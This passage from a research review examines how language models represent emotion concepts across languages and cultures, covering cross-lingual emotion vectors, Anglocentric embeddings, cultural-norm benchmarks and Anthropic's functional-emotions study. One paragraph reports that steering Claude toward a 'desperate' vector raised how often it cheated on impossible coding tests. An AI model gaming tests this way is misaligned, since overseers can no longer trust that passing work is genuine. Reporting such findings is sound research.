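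The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as all the model's features together, and better than features found in neither collection. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A program trained on one language could also predict ratings in the other, though less accurately than in the language it was trained on.

So the models probably represent some emotional information in the same way in both languages. The comparison with features outside both collections is weaker evidence. In one version of the analysis, the English collection had 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947, so each "emotion space" contained about half of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. Two random halves would share about 4,000. The outside features were those that no word in either set had activated, so many of them may respond to hardly any single words, emotional or not. In another version with 131,072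 features, the collections were more selective, making up only 10 and 13 percent of the total.

The result also concerns only valence and arousal, which Russell regards as common to everyone, so English and Chinese speakers could still divide unpleasant, activated states differently.

### One emotion space for several languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *EMOTIONS WHERE ART THOU*, claim to have found a "universal emotional subspace" in language models. They used artificial texts made by rewriting neutral sentences to express different emotions, averaged the model's activity over each text, and found the directions along which the averages varied most. Because the texts differed mainly in emotion, these directions should mostly represent emotion.

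They then compared this space with the models' activity on eight collections of human-written texts in English, Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi, including tweets, news headlines, short stories and old German plays. For each emotion, they averaged the positions of all texts with that label to get a centroid, then calculated its cosine with the centroid for the same emotion in the artificial texts.

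| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before assistant training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1, after assistant training | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 2, before assistant training | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, after assistant training | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The other languages do about as well as English in most rows. But centroids in a language model often point in roughly the same direction whatever the texts are about, so a cosine of 0.84 between two centroids for anger is much better evidence if the cosine between anger and fear is far lower.

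Stricter tests gave weaker results. A simple classifier that used only positions in the emotion space identified the emotion of human-written texts with 39 to 47 percent accuracy, depending on the model and language group, which is above chance. The distances between texts were also often distorted, severely so in about half the layers of OLMo 2 after assistant training. Reichman and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the directions of emotions, not the exact distances between them.

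The most important direction resembled valence, the second resembled power, or how much control a person has, and arousal came fourth. Power also ranked above arousal in the GRID studies, so language models may have learned something similar from text. However, the researchers interpreted each direction by looking at where a handful of emotions fell along it, and with so few emotions, several labels could fit equally well.

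### Do models work through English?

A shared emotion space could combine what a model has learned from all its languages, or it could consist largely of English concepts with other languages' words attached. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) tested something like the second possibility for ordinary words by reading out which word each layer of a Llama 2 model favoured after a non-English prompt. The middle layers tended to favour the English version of the answer, and the last layers favoured the version in the right language. The researchers concluded that the model's concepts are closer to English than to other languages, but that the model does not literally translate everything into English.

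This evidence is hard to apply to emotion. The middle layers might favour "shy" after a Korean sentence because it is the nearest word in the model's output vocabulary, even if the model's underlying concept also covers shame. A better test would use *pukkŭrŏpta* in sentences about a shy child and about an adult caught lying. If the middle layers separated these uses as sharply as they separate "shy" from "ashamed" in English sentences, that would suggest the model follows the English distinction. This would not be conclusive, because Korean speakers may draw the distinction too.

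Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, report another kind of evidence for English bias. They wrote nine short English stories, each about a different emotion or a neutral scene, and had a model paraphrase each one 50 times. They averaged the activity of Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, over each story's paraphrases and found the main direction along which the nine averages differed. This direction represented valence well enough to separate positive from negative English film reviews with an AUC of 0.83.

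They then translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and repeated the procedure. The new directions sorted the English reviews no better than chance. In mT0-base, a multilingual model, the directions from all three languages sorted the English reviews at least as well as the original English direction had.

Radwan and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's failure to English bias. But if the model had converted the Japanese stories into English-like concepts, the Japanese direction should have worked on English reviews. The direction's failure there suggests that the model either understood the translations poorly or represented valence differently in each language. The researchers also measured activity in the second-to-last layer, where a model may already be preparing to produce words in a particular language. Directions from earlier layers might have been more similar across languages,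 as Wendler and colleagues' results suggest.

### Labelling emotions and representing them

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree sharply about how similarly models represent different languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that the vectors for different languages are nearly the same, while Radwan and colleagues report that valence directions often differ greatly between languages.

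| | Cosine between languages |
|---|---|
| Function vectors in Qwen3-8B | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Function vectors in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Valence directions, English and Spanish | 0.47 |
| Valence directions, Spanish and French | 0.46 |
| Valence directions, English and French | 0.16 |

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and one of 0.16 to about 81 degrees, close to a right angle. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so at 0.16 English and French still have something in common.

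A function vector summarises how a model's activity responds to worked examples of a task. Xue and colleagues gave the models sentences labelled with emotions, in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. They averaged the output of each of a few attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and added the averages together. This produced one vector per language for the whole task, with no separate vectors for emotions such as joy or fear. When the researchers later added a vector to the model's activity, the model tended to label emotions without seeing any examples.

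The vectors worked well across languages. The English vector raised Qwen3-8B's score on German sentences from 16.9 to 44.1 out of 100, slightly more than the German vector did. The researchers also tested prompts that mixed the emotion labels with irrelevant ones, such as colours and nations. The model labelled the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No.'" as "yellow" without a vector and as "fear" with one.

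The change from "yellow" to "fear" suggests that the vector specifies what kind of answer to give. The instruction "choose an emotion label" would be the same across languages even if what the model has learned about fear were stored elsewhere and differed between them. Xue and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the task, and they don't claim to have found shared emotion concepts.

The calculation may also make the function vectors look more alike than they are. They are sums of average activity, so they include whatever the attention heads do on almost any prompt. If the English vector were (10, 2, 0) and the Chinese one were (10, 0, 2), with the 10 representing this general activity, their cosine would be 100/104, or about 0.96. Without the general part, they would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0. Radwan and colleagues subtracted the average of their nine stories before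 finding the valence direction, which removes most of this general activity. Researchers could find out how much of the similarity is specific to emotion by comparing the vector for labelling emotions with one for labelling something else, such as topics.

The low cosines for valence have problems too, because they come from only nine stories per language and the main direction usually accounted for about half the variation among the story averages. If another difference, such as arousal, was nearly as large in the French stories, the main French direction could have partly reflected that difference, which would lower the cosine even if the model represented valence the same way in both languages. Rewording the English stories barely changed how the direction ordered the test items, with an average correlation above 0.93, but two directions can order items almost identically and still have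 a low cosine.

### Categories translated in advance

Wu, Reichman, Xue, Radwan and their colleagues all used the same emotion categories in every language they compared. Like the GRID's translated terms, these categories can't reveal a concept that exists in only one of the languages.

Suppose a model has learned 30 emotion concepts from Chinese text, and 26 of them closely match English concepts. A study of only those 26 would find almost perfect agreement, whether or not the model had learned the other four. One of those four might be *wěiqu*, roughly the hurt of being treated unfairly and having to put up with it. Wu and colleagues mention Japanese and German words that are hard to translate, but none of their 26 categories was chosen because it is distinctive of Chinese.

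Studies of this kind can still find differences within the categories they test, and the weaker predictions between English and Chinese may be one example. But these studies can't show how much of a language's emotional vocabulary lies outside those categories, or whether its speakers would group emotions the same way. A model might represent the Korean equivalents of "shy" and "ashamed" much as it represents the English words, and also have a broad concept for *pukkŭrŏpta* that nobody tested.

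Jung and colleagues' study is less affected by this flaw because its Korean and English word lists came from separate sources in each language, so it can find Korean words that have no English equivalent. But it relies on bilinguals to identify words without equivalents, and it can't detect a concept that neither language has a word for. The study also dropped words with several equivalents, which removed many of the cases where one language draws a distinction that the other doesn't.

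A fuller test could start with all the Korean and English adjectives in EVOKE, without pairing them. Researchers would group each language's words using the model's representations, then ask bilinguals which Korean groups match English ones. This could reveal a Korean group that combines shyness and shame, or one with no English counterpart. Researchers would also need to ask Korean speakers to group the Korean words themselves, since a group found in a model might only reflect which words appear in the same kinds of text.

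### The same emotion geometry in different models

Different models can also produce similar results within one language. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He had each model read short passages about 21 emotions, named by English words such as "afraid", "grateful" and "brooding". Like Anthropic researchers before him, he extracted an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, for each emotion. He then compared the models' similarity scores for all 210 pairs of emotions.

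The tables from five model families correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. Those for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, although the two models behaved very differently in tests of how readily they give way to users and follow instructions. Assistant training also changed the tables very little, with correlations of at least 0.92 between versions before and after it. This is some evidence that such training does not flatten what a model has learned about emotion, but it concerns only the arrangement of English words. A model could keep the same arrangement and still learn to give relentlessly positive answers.

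Jeong thinks language modelling itself is a more likely explanation for emotion geometry than a model's size or a particular developer's training methods. Models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters have similar geometries, so size can't be the main explanation. The only smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, was hard to compare before assistant training because nearly all its vectors pointed the same way. One developer's methods can't explain the result either, because the five model families come from four developers.

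But "language modelling" includes both the task of predicting text and the training text. If these models learned from similar, mostly English text, they could develop similar geometries even if Korean text would have produced a different one. Valence may also account for much of the agreement, since eight of the 21 words are clearly pleasant and eleven are unpleasant. Any two models that separated these groups would have fairly similar tables. Researchers could test whether the geometry depends on a culture's texts by training otherwise identical models on text from different languages and comparing words that speakers of each language had supplied.

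Researchers would also have to use the same procedure in every model. When Jeong extracted the vectors from stories a model had written, the resulting similarity table had a correlation with the table from passages the model had read of only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, each model resembled other developers' models more than itself under a different procedure. A low cosine between two languages, such as the 0.16 for English and French, is therefore hard to interpret until researchers know how much the cosine would vary within one language.

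## Whose emotional norms multilingual models reproduce

If a model represents Korean and English emotion words similarly, the shared representation could reflect how English speakers think about emotions, how Korean speakers do, or some mixture. Only a comparison with people can show which. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues made an early attempt at such a comparison in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023).

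They began with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model used mainly for its embeddings. They put 271 English emotion words into sentences such as "I feel joy" and machine-translated them. For each emotion, they listed the distances to the other emotions, then correlated that list with the matching list from another language or model. For comparison, they used four monolingual models, one for each language.

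| | Monolingual model and XLM-RoBERTa, same language | Match with English, monolingual models | Match with English, XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | | |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Emotion words in other languages were arranged much more like the English ones in the multilingual model than in monolingual models. Only English kept most of its monolingual arrangement. Havaldar and colleagues therefore call the embeddings "Anglocentric". They attribute this to training text such as Wikipedia, which covers the same topics in many languages, and to a later training method that places a translation at the same point as the English sentence.

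The comparison favours English somewhat. Facebook researchers built both the English model and XLM-RoBERTa, while other groups built the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese models from different text, so English would probably have changed least even if no language had influenced another. The word list was also English, and its 271 words translated into only 210 different Chinese ones.

Havaldar and colleagues also looked for a known cultural difference, that Americans accept pride more readily and shame less readily than Japanese people do. The embeddings showed weak signs of this in valence but not in arousal. When GPT-3 was given scenes such as receiving an award in front of colleagues, pride was not consistently more likely in its English responses, nor shame in its Japanese ones.

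Finally, Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 19 questions based on Mesquita's research, such as how it would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. Two fluent speakers of each language rated how closely the answers matched what a native speaker would say. The Chinese and Japanese answers scored lower than the English answers to prompts that began "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". The researchers concluded that GPT-4 responds in Japanese like "an American fluent in Japanese but unaware of Japanese culture or values".

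Their main example doesn't fit that description. When prompted in Japanese, GPT-4 described confronting a friend at the friend's home as fun and exciting. Few Americans would describe it that way either. The Japanese prompt used *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest, so GPT-4's answer may have been about a game.

### Korean and English similarity judgements

Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, took 57 emotion concepts from English-language research, and 29 bilinguals helped choose the Korean equivalents. Then 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers rated pairs of these emotions for similarity, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated each pair ten times in each language.

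The Korean and English speakers' similarity tables correlated at 0.72. Both groups separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but they differed on details. "Unhappiness" was close to anger and exasperation for Korean speakers, and to despair and hopelessness for English speakers. English speakers also saw guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did.

| | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
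|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted in English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted in English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, prompted in Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted in Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Even when prompted in Korean, GPT-4o and Claude gave ratings closer to those of English speakers than to those of Korean speakers. When Kwon and colleagues predicted the models' ratings from both human groups at once, switching the prompts to Korean raised the weight of the Korean ratings from 0.14 to 0.37 for GPT-4o and from 0.12 to 0.44 for Claude, but the English ratings still had a weight of about 0.7. So the models had learned something specific to Korean, but it only modestly changed a mostly English pattern of ratings.

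Kwon and colleagues square the correlation of 0.72 to get 52 percent shared variance, and interpret the other 48 percent as a sign of language-specific patterns. Some of that 48 percent must be noise, because few people rated each pair of concepts and a different group would have given somewhat different averages. The 57 concepts form 1,596 pairs. Each English speaker rated 30 pairs and each Korean speaker 60, so a pair received about 16 English ratings and 14 Korean ones.

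The reliability of such averages is the correlation we would expect between them and the averages from a fresh sample of the same size. Noise lowers the correlation between two groups roughly like this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(English reliability × Korean reliability)

The models' results set a minimum for the English reliability. Nothing should correlate with a noisy average at more than the square root of its reliability, so Claude's 0.93 implies a reliability of at least 0.93², or about 0.86. If individual Koreans rated as consistently as individual English speakers, the Korean reliability would be at least about 0.85. With both reliabilities at their minimum, the true correlation would be 0.72 / √(0.86 × 0.85), or about 0.84, and the unshared variance would fall to 29 percent. Under that assumption about Korean raters, the real figure would be between 29 and 48 percent.

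The Korean ratings may have been noisier than that. Korean speakers gave moderate similarity ratings to odd pairs such as boredom and horror, or happiness and regret. This could be a real difference, but tired raters who stay near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, and each Korean speaker rated twice as many pairs as each English speaker. Noisy Korean averages would also make the models seem to match Korean speakers less closely than they do. But the Korean averages would have to be about a quarter less reliable than the English ones to explain the whole gap in the models' results. Correlating the average ratings from two random halves of the Korean sample would show whether they were.

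### Models misjudge Americans too

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not describe Americans well, which is evidence against the idea that they simply reproduce American norms. The study gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, a survey from *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024). In the original survey, 598 European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The models answered each question 190 times in the role of someone from each country, in Spanish for Mexico and Chile.

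Latin Americans expressed socially engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups.

One of the study's tables lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which contradicts its text. The text is right, because Salvador and colleagues class guilt and shame as engaging, and *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* classes anger as disengaging. The mistake is probably only in the table, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues reproduced the original human findings with their own analysis and call guilt engaging when they discuss the models' ratings.

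Among pleasant emotions, people in both groups expressed engaging ones, such as closeness to others, more than disengaging ones. Among unpleasant emotions, they expressed disengaging ones, such as frustration, more. European Americans' overall preference for disengaging emotions must therefore come from the unpleasant ones. Five of the six models reproduced both patterns, but they exaggerated friendliness and closeness so much, especially for European Americans, that engaging emotions outranked disengaging ones overall.

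The models' answers also varied too little. European Americans' ratings were about as varied as if they had used five of the six points on the scale equally often, while the models effectively used fewer than three. Making the models' sampling more random did not reliably bring their answers closer to people's.

When Bhattacharyya and colleagues switched the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English, all six models matched the human findings better. The models' scores, which added a point for each finding reproduced and subtracted one for each finding reversed, rose by one to four points. The researchers suggest that the models contain more information about Latin Americans in English than in Spanish.

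The language of the prompts may be a simpler explanation for the improvement. Most of it came on findings that compare Latin Americans with European Americans, and the European American prompts were always in English. In the "Machine Culture" study, English prompts raised models' ratings of pleasant states regardless of culture. If Spanish prompts lower ratings a little, the Latin American characters will seem less expressive than the European American ones until both answer in the same language. Running the European American prompts in Spanish would distinguish between the two explanations.

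### Predicting how people would feel

*CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 questions such as "How would you feel when you did not tip the waiter at the restaurant?" For each question, at least five people from each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and each country's majority answer counted as correct. The countries' answers agreed only 29 to 55 percent of the time, so a model that gave one country's answers everywhere would do badly.

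GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt named the country was:

| | Prompt in English | Prompt in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% (Spanish) |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% (Arabic) |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% (Amharic) |
| Germany | 51% | 50% (German) |
| India | 40% | 40% (Hindi) |

GPT-4 did much better on the same questions in English, so the drop in Amharic suggests a problem with the language more than with knowledge of Ethiopia. Naming the country also helped, by 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi but by only one point in Spanish. GPT-4 still often gave the same answer for every country. For example, it predicted guilt about the tip for all of them, although most Germans and Emiratis chose neutral.

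The human answers are an imperfect standard. Most of the German raters also chose "neutral" for parents arranging their marriage without asking them, which is hard to believe of Germans in general. Some raters may have used "neutral" when they had no clear answer. If so, a model could score well on Germany by often answering "neutral", which might be how the small model Ministral-8B reached 72 percent there.

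Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, tested whether models could respond with empathy in Korean. They adapted 1,280 English dialogues for Korean readers and wrote 80 more about *han* and about *jeong*, a bond of affection that grows through shared experience. For example, a Korean might show warmth on a friend's birthday by asking whether the friend had eaten seaweed soup that morning. On average, five models identified the emotion in 36.8 percent of the English dialogues and 32.7 percent of the Korean versions.

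Four Koreans also rated the models' replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness:

| Model | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.64 |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2 | 2.14 |
| Mistral | 2.04 |

The Korean company LG trained EXAONE on a large body of Korean text. Lee and colleagues argue that its lead over models of similar size comes from cultural knowledge and not just better Korean. But their definition of cultural appropriateness includes correct grammar, so better Korean would directly raise the score. EXAONE was also slightly worse than Llama at recognising emotions in the Korean dialogues. Claude did best, though it isn't specialised for Korean, so a more capable model can apparently make up for a smaller share of Korean text.

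The models almost never recognised *han* and *jeong* from the words alone. With Korean dictionary definitions, average accuracy rose to 13.5 percent for *han* and 17.7 percent for *jeong*. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of Korean readers choosing from the same 34 emotions, since a dialogue about *han* could also fit sadness or anger.

In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) separated the culture of the person who has an emotion from the culture of the person who interprets it. They used 5,250 descriptions of emotional events that students in 15 countries had written for an older survey. They asked six models to name the writer's emotion while playing a person from each of the 15 countries.

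The role hardly affected GPT-4o's accuracy, which averaged between 72 and 75 percent for each of the 15 roles. When the role matched the writer's country, accuracy averaged 74 percent, the same as overall. Accuracy varied much more with the writer's country, from 62 percent for events from China to 80 percent for those from Austria and Malawi.

GPT-4o did better on events from Malawi, Honduras and India than on events from the United States, and it did as poorly on Swedish events as on Zambian ones, so those differences do not separate Western countries from the rest. The study used English versions of all the texts, so a terse description or a poor translation could make a country's events look hard to interpret.

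### Models released in 2026

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and the research on newer ones mostly concerns other kinds of norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, on everyday norms in up to 90 societies. The models underestimated how much societies differ. Prompting them in local languages reduced this underestimate by 22 to 69 percent, but the added differences did not consistently match the real ones.

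*ArtECulture* (2026) tested how well models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, predict how people from three cultures would feel about images. Accuracy differed greatly between the cultures, and prompt language alone could not explain the gaps. Further training on examples from the benchmark helped the most.

*Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, July 2026) reported that Claude is warmer in Arabic. It drew on Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to occur together and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

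Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas more often. They leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often. Anthropic points out that someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan might therefore judge the plan differently from someone who asks in Russian.

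So Claude does not behave like the same English speaker in every language. But the study didn't compare Claude with Arabic or Hindi speakers, so the extra warmth could match their norms or exaggerate them. Some of it may also come from the labelling, if Claude counts a polite formula that is routine in Arabic as a sign of warmth. Anthropic does not yet know the cause, but suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that the text in some languages includes more professional writing.

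### English text, assistant training or stereotypes

Researchers offer three main explanations for these mismatches. Models may have learned mostly from English text. Assistant training may have made their responses friendly and positive whatever the culture. Or a prompt such as "You are a person from Zambia" may elicit a stereotype.

English-heavy training text best explains what Kwon and colleagues found. Judging unhappiness to be closer to despair than to anger doesn't make a model friendlier, so assistant training wouldn't obviously produce that judgment, and the prompts named no country. Assistant training also can't explain the pattern in XLM-RoBERTa, which had none. Jeong found that such training barely changed the arrangement of English emotion words, which also suggests that the pattern comes from the text.

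But the amount of text in a language doesn't predict performance very well. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) gave models the same scenarios in seven languages and scored their answers against each culture's own responses. On the written scenarios, GPT-4o scored 54 percent in English and 50 in Swahili, but only 45 in Spanish and 40 in Chinese, although far more text exists in Spanish and Chinese than in Swahili. The Swahili answers may have been easier to predict, but a shortage of text can hardly be the main reason for the low Chinese score.

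A shortage of American text also cannot explain why models misjudge European Americans. Assistant training is a more plausible explanation, because developers reward models for being warm and agreeable, and the six models exaggerated the emotions that such an assistant would express. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test versions of the models from before assistant training. American text could also have misled the models if Americans write about closeness more than they report expressing it in a survey.

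Stereotypes seem to explain the least. If models relied heavily on them, naming a country should exaggerate cultural differences. Instead, GPT-4 predicted guilt about the tip in all six countries, the models portrayed European Americans as less proud and angry than the stereotype suggests, and the 2026 models underestimated differences in everyday norms. Turdubaeva and Lee found that models attributed shame more often when playing a Chinese person. But GPT-4o also interpreted Chinese events better in that role, at 67 percent compared with 62 percent on average, so the assumption that Chinese people feel shame more often may have been partly correct.

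*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared naming a country in the prompt with writing in its language, using 600 requests for advice in 12 languages, and found that the two changed the emotional expression in the replies in different ways. The replies a model gives in English when playing a Korean may therefore be a poor guide to the replies Korean users get when they write to it in Korean.

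## Which culture's concepts would make up a model's emotions

Emotion concepts could make up a model's emotions only if they influenced what happens inside it, as constructionists think they do in people. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models.

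They began with 171 English emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, under orders never to use the word or a close synonym. A nervous character had to show it through sweaty palms or a faltering voice. The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its internal activity over all the stories for each word. They calculated each word's emotion vector like this:

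emotion vector = average activity for the word − average activity for all 171 words

They also removed the main patterns of activity found in unemotional dialogues.

The direction along which the vectors differed most accounted for 26 percent of their variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The next direction accounted for 15 percent and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, since they would expect a similar result even from a simple embedding model.

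The experiments on preferences are more informative. Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as explaining science simply or helping to defraud the elderly, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. To test whether the vectors affected these choices, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. The highest and lowest activities were about 2,360 points apart. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of adding a vector on preference had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly that vector had correlated with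 preference before steering.

Steering also changed how often Claude cheated on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 percent of the time under strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 percent under strong steering towards it. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on those of a person with an emotion and driven by the model's concept of that emotion. They stress that this does not imply that Claude feels anything.

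### What 171 English words can reveal

The study reports no experiment in another language, and its list has no borrowed words like "schadenfreude". It cites Wu and colleagues' work on English and Chinese but does not repeat the comparison. The only trace of another language is a Chinese character meaning "shake", which the "surprised" vector made more likely as output. So a vector from English stories can influence Chinese output, but one character doesn't show which culture's concept of surprise the vector represents.

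Researchers can use a list of English emotion words to show that a model has a usable concept of guilt or calm. They would miss a concept that English has no word for, or see it only as a mixture of English ones. The choice of words also affects every vector, because the researchers subtracted the average for all 171 words from each one. Adding twenty Korean words to the list would have slightly changed the vector for "ashamed".

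When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "ashamed" and "humiliated" fell into one that Claude labelled "Despair and Shame", while "embarrassed" and "self-conscious" fell into "Fear and Overwhelm". "Shy" was not on the list of words. If Claude had learned a single broad concept for *pukkŭrŏpta*, this analysis would have split it between two clusters and left out its mild end, shyness.

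The story topics include a high school reunion, a yard sale and an apartment building "going condo", so Claude mostly portrayed emotions in American situations. Which model writes the stories can also matter a good deal. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories by each. Valence appeared whichever model wrote the stories, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The correlation with arousal reached 0.41 to 0.45 on Gemma's stories but never exceeded about 0.2 on Apertus's, even when Apertus itself read them. If two models given nearly the same instructions can differ this much, stories by Korean authors might change the results further.

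### The conditional argument

Sofroniew and colleagues remark that models have learned "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion", which reminds them of Barrett's theory. The remark suggests an argument:

1. An emotion arises when learned concepts give meaning to affect, a more basic kind of feeling.
2. Those concepts vary by culture.
3. A language model learns its concepts from text that people in particular cultures wrote.
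4. So any emotions the model had would bear the mark of those cultures.

The argument assumes that a model's emotions would arise the way a person's do, and it could be correct even if no model has ever had an emotion.

A constructionist has good reason to reject that assumption. In people, the concepts give meaning to sensations from the heart, lungs and gut, and a model has no such sensations. Lindquist and colleagues compare emotion to salt, and in those terms a model has the chlorine (concepts) but not the sodium (bodily sensations). The valence and arousal directions don't make up for this lack, since they may only represent knowledge about how pleasant or agitated emotions are.

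The most likely substitute for affect is whatever connects the vectors to preferences. The pleasantness of an emotion word, as Claude rated it, correlated at 0.76 with how well the word's vector predicted Claude's preferences, so something like a general scale of good and bad influences its choices. But Russell's core affect is always present, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state. Their vectors track the emotion most relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story. When they trained a detector for a speaker's lasting emotion, it responded to ordinary text that had little emotional content. They add that a model can look back at earlier tokens at any point, so it may not have to hold a state continuously. The evidence for affect is thin, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) rightly concludes that the best evidence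 concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, ask whether a system, with or without a body, does two things that emotions do in people: interpret a situation in context, and then reorganise its processing. A frightened person, for example, attends to the threat, decides faster and remains in that state for a while. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. But studies of the brain have found that one emotion produces different patterns of activity on different occasions, so they think a single consistent fear vector reflects knowledge of what "fear" means. They also argue that Claude's emotion representations influence its output as any other feature of the context would, rather than reorganising its processing.

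Their point about consistency is weaker than it seems. Averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector however much the stories differ, so we can't tell from it whether Claude's activity is uniform from one case to the next. And although the network's structure is fixed, the weight it gives each earlier word changes with the input. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept emotions in a system without a body if the change in processing were broad and sustained, as it is when a threatened crowd acts together. Measuring whether steering towards "afraid" makes a model give more weight to threatening words, and for how long, would come close to testing this, but nobody in this exchange did so.

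A basic emotion theorist could object to the first premise. If fear is an evolved emotion that all humans share, a model's fear would be the same whether it had learned the word from Korean or English. But Ekman's criteria for a basic emotion include a distinctive physiology and a facial signal, which evolution gave no model, so they are mostly a reason to doubt that a model has basic emotions at all. The objection works better as a claim about text. If people everywhere have the same few emotions, then text in every language describes them, and a model would learn much the same core from each. Culture would still affect what triggers each emotion and who may show it, so the objection only narrows the question.

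A modest form of the second premise is safe, since emotion concepts do differ between languages. But the GRID profiles of common emotion words are similar enough across languages that the cultural influence might be slight. The third premise leaves out assistant training, which relies partly on raters whose cultures are seldom publicly known. A body of text is also an uneven sample of a culture, with far more quarrels from novels than from people's homes.

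### Five answers

If this weaker form of the argument holds, the simplest answer is that a model's emotions would reflect English speakers' concepts. Even when prompted in Korean, GPT-4o and Claude judged emotions more as English speakers do than as Koreans do. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports a similar lean in values. It placed a model called JEV on a scale where 0 stands for its answers when playing Americans and 1 for its answers when playing Saudis. Without a role, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. However, both ends of the scale are JEV's own impressions of these groups, so its default answers could be some way from what real Americans think. The claim that a model's emotions reflect English speakers' concepts would be wrong if a model prompted in Korean agreed with Koreans on the pairs of emotions that the two groups judge differently, such as unhappiness and anger.

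Perhaps the concepts change with the language of the prompt. Models' answers do, though they don't always become more like those of the people who speak the language. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude expressed more collectivist values when a prompt was in the user's language than when an English prompt named the same country, while Gemini expressed less collectivist ones. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4o and ERNIE pairs of smiling faces and asked which they would rather be. The models chose the bigger smile 73 percent of the time in English and 65 percent in Chinese, which fits Americans' stronger preference for big smiles compared with East Asians. Yet ERNIE, the Chinese model, chose the bigger smile 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-4o, the American one.

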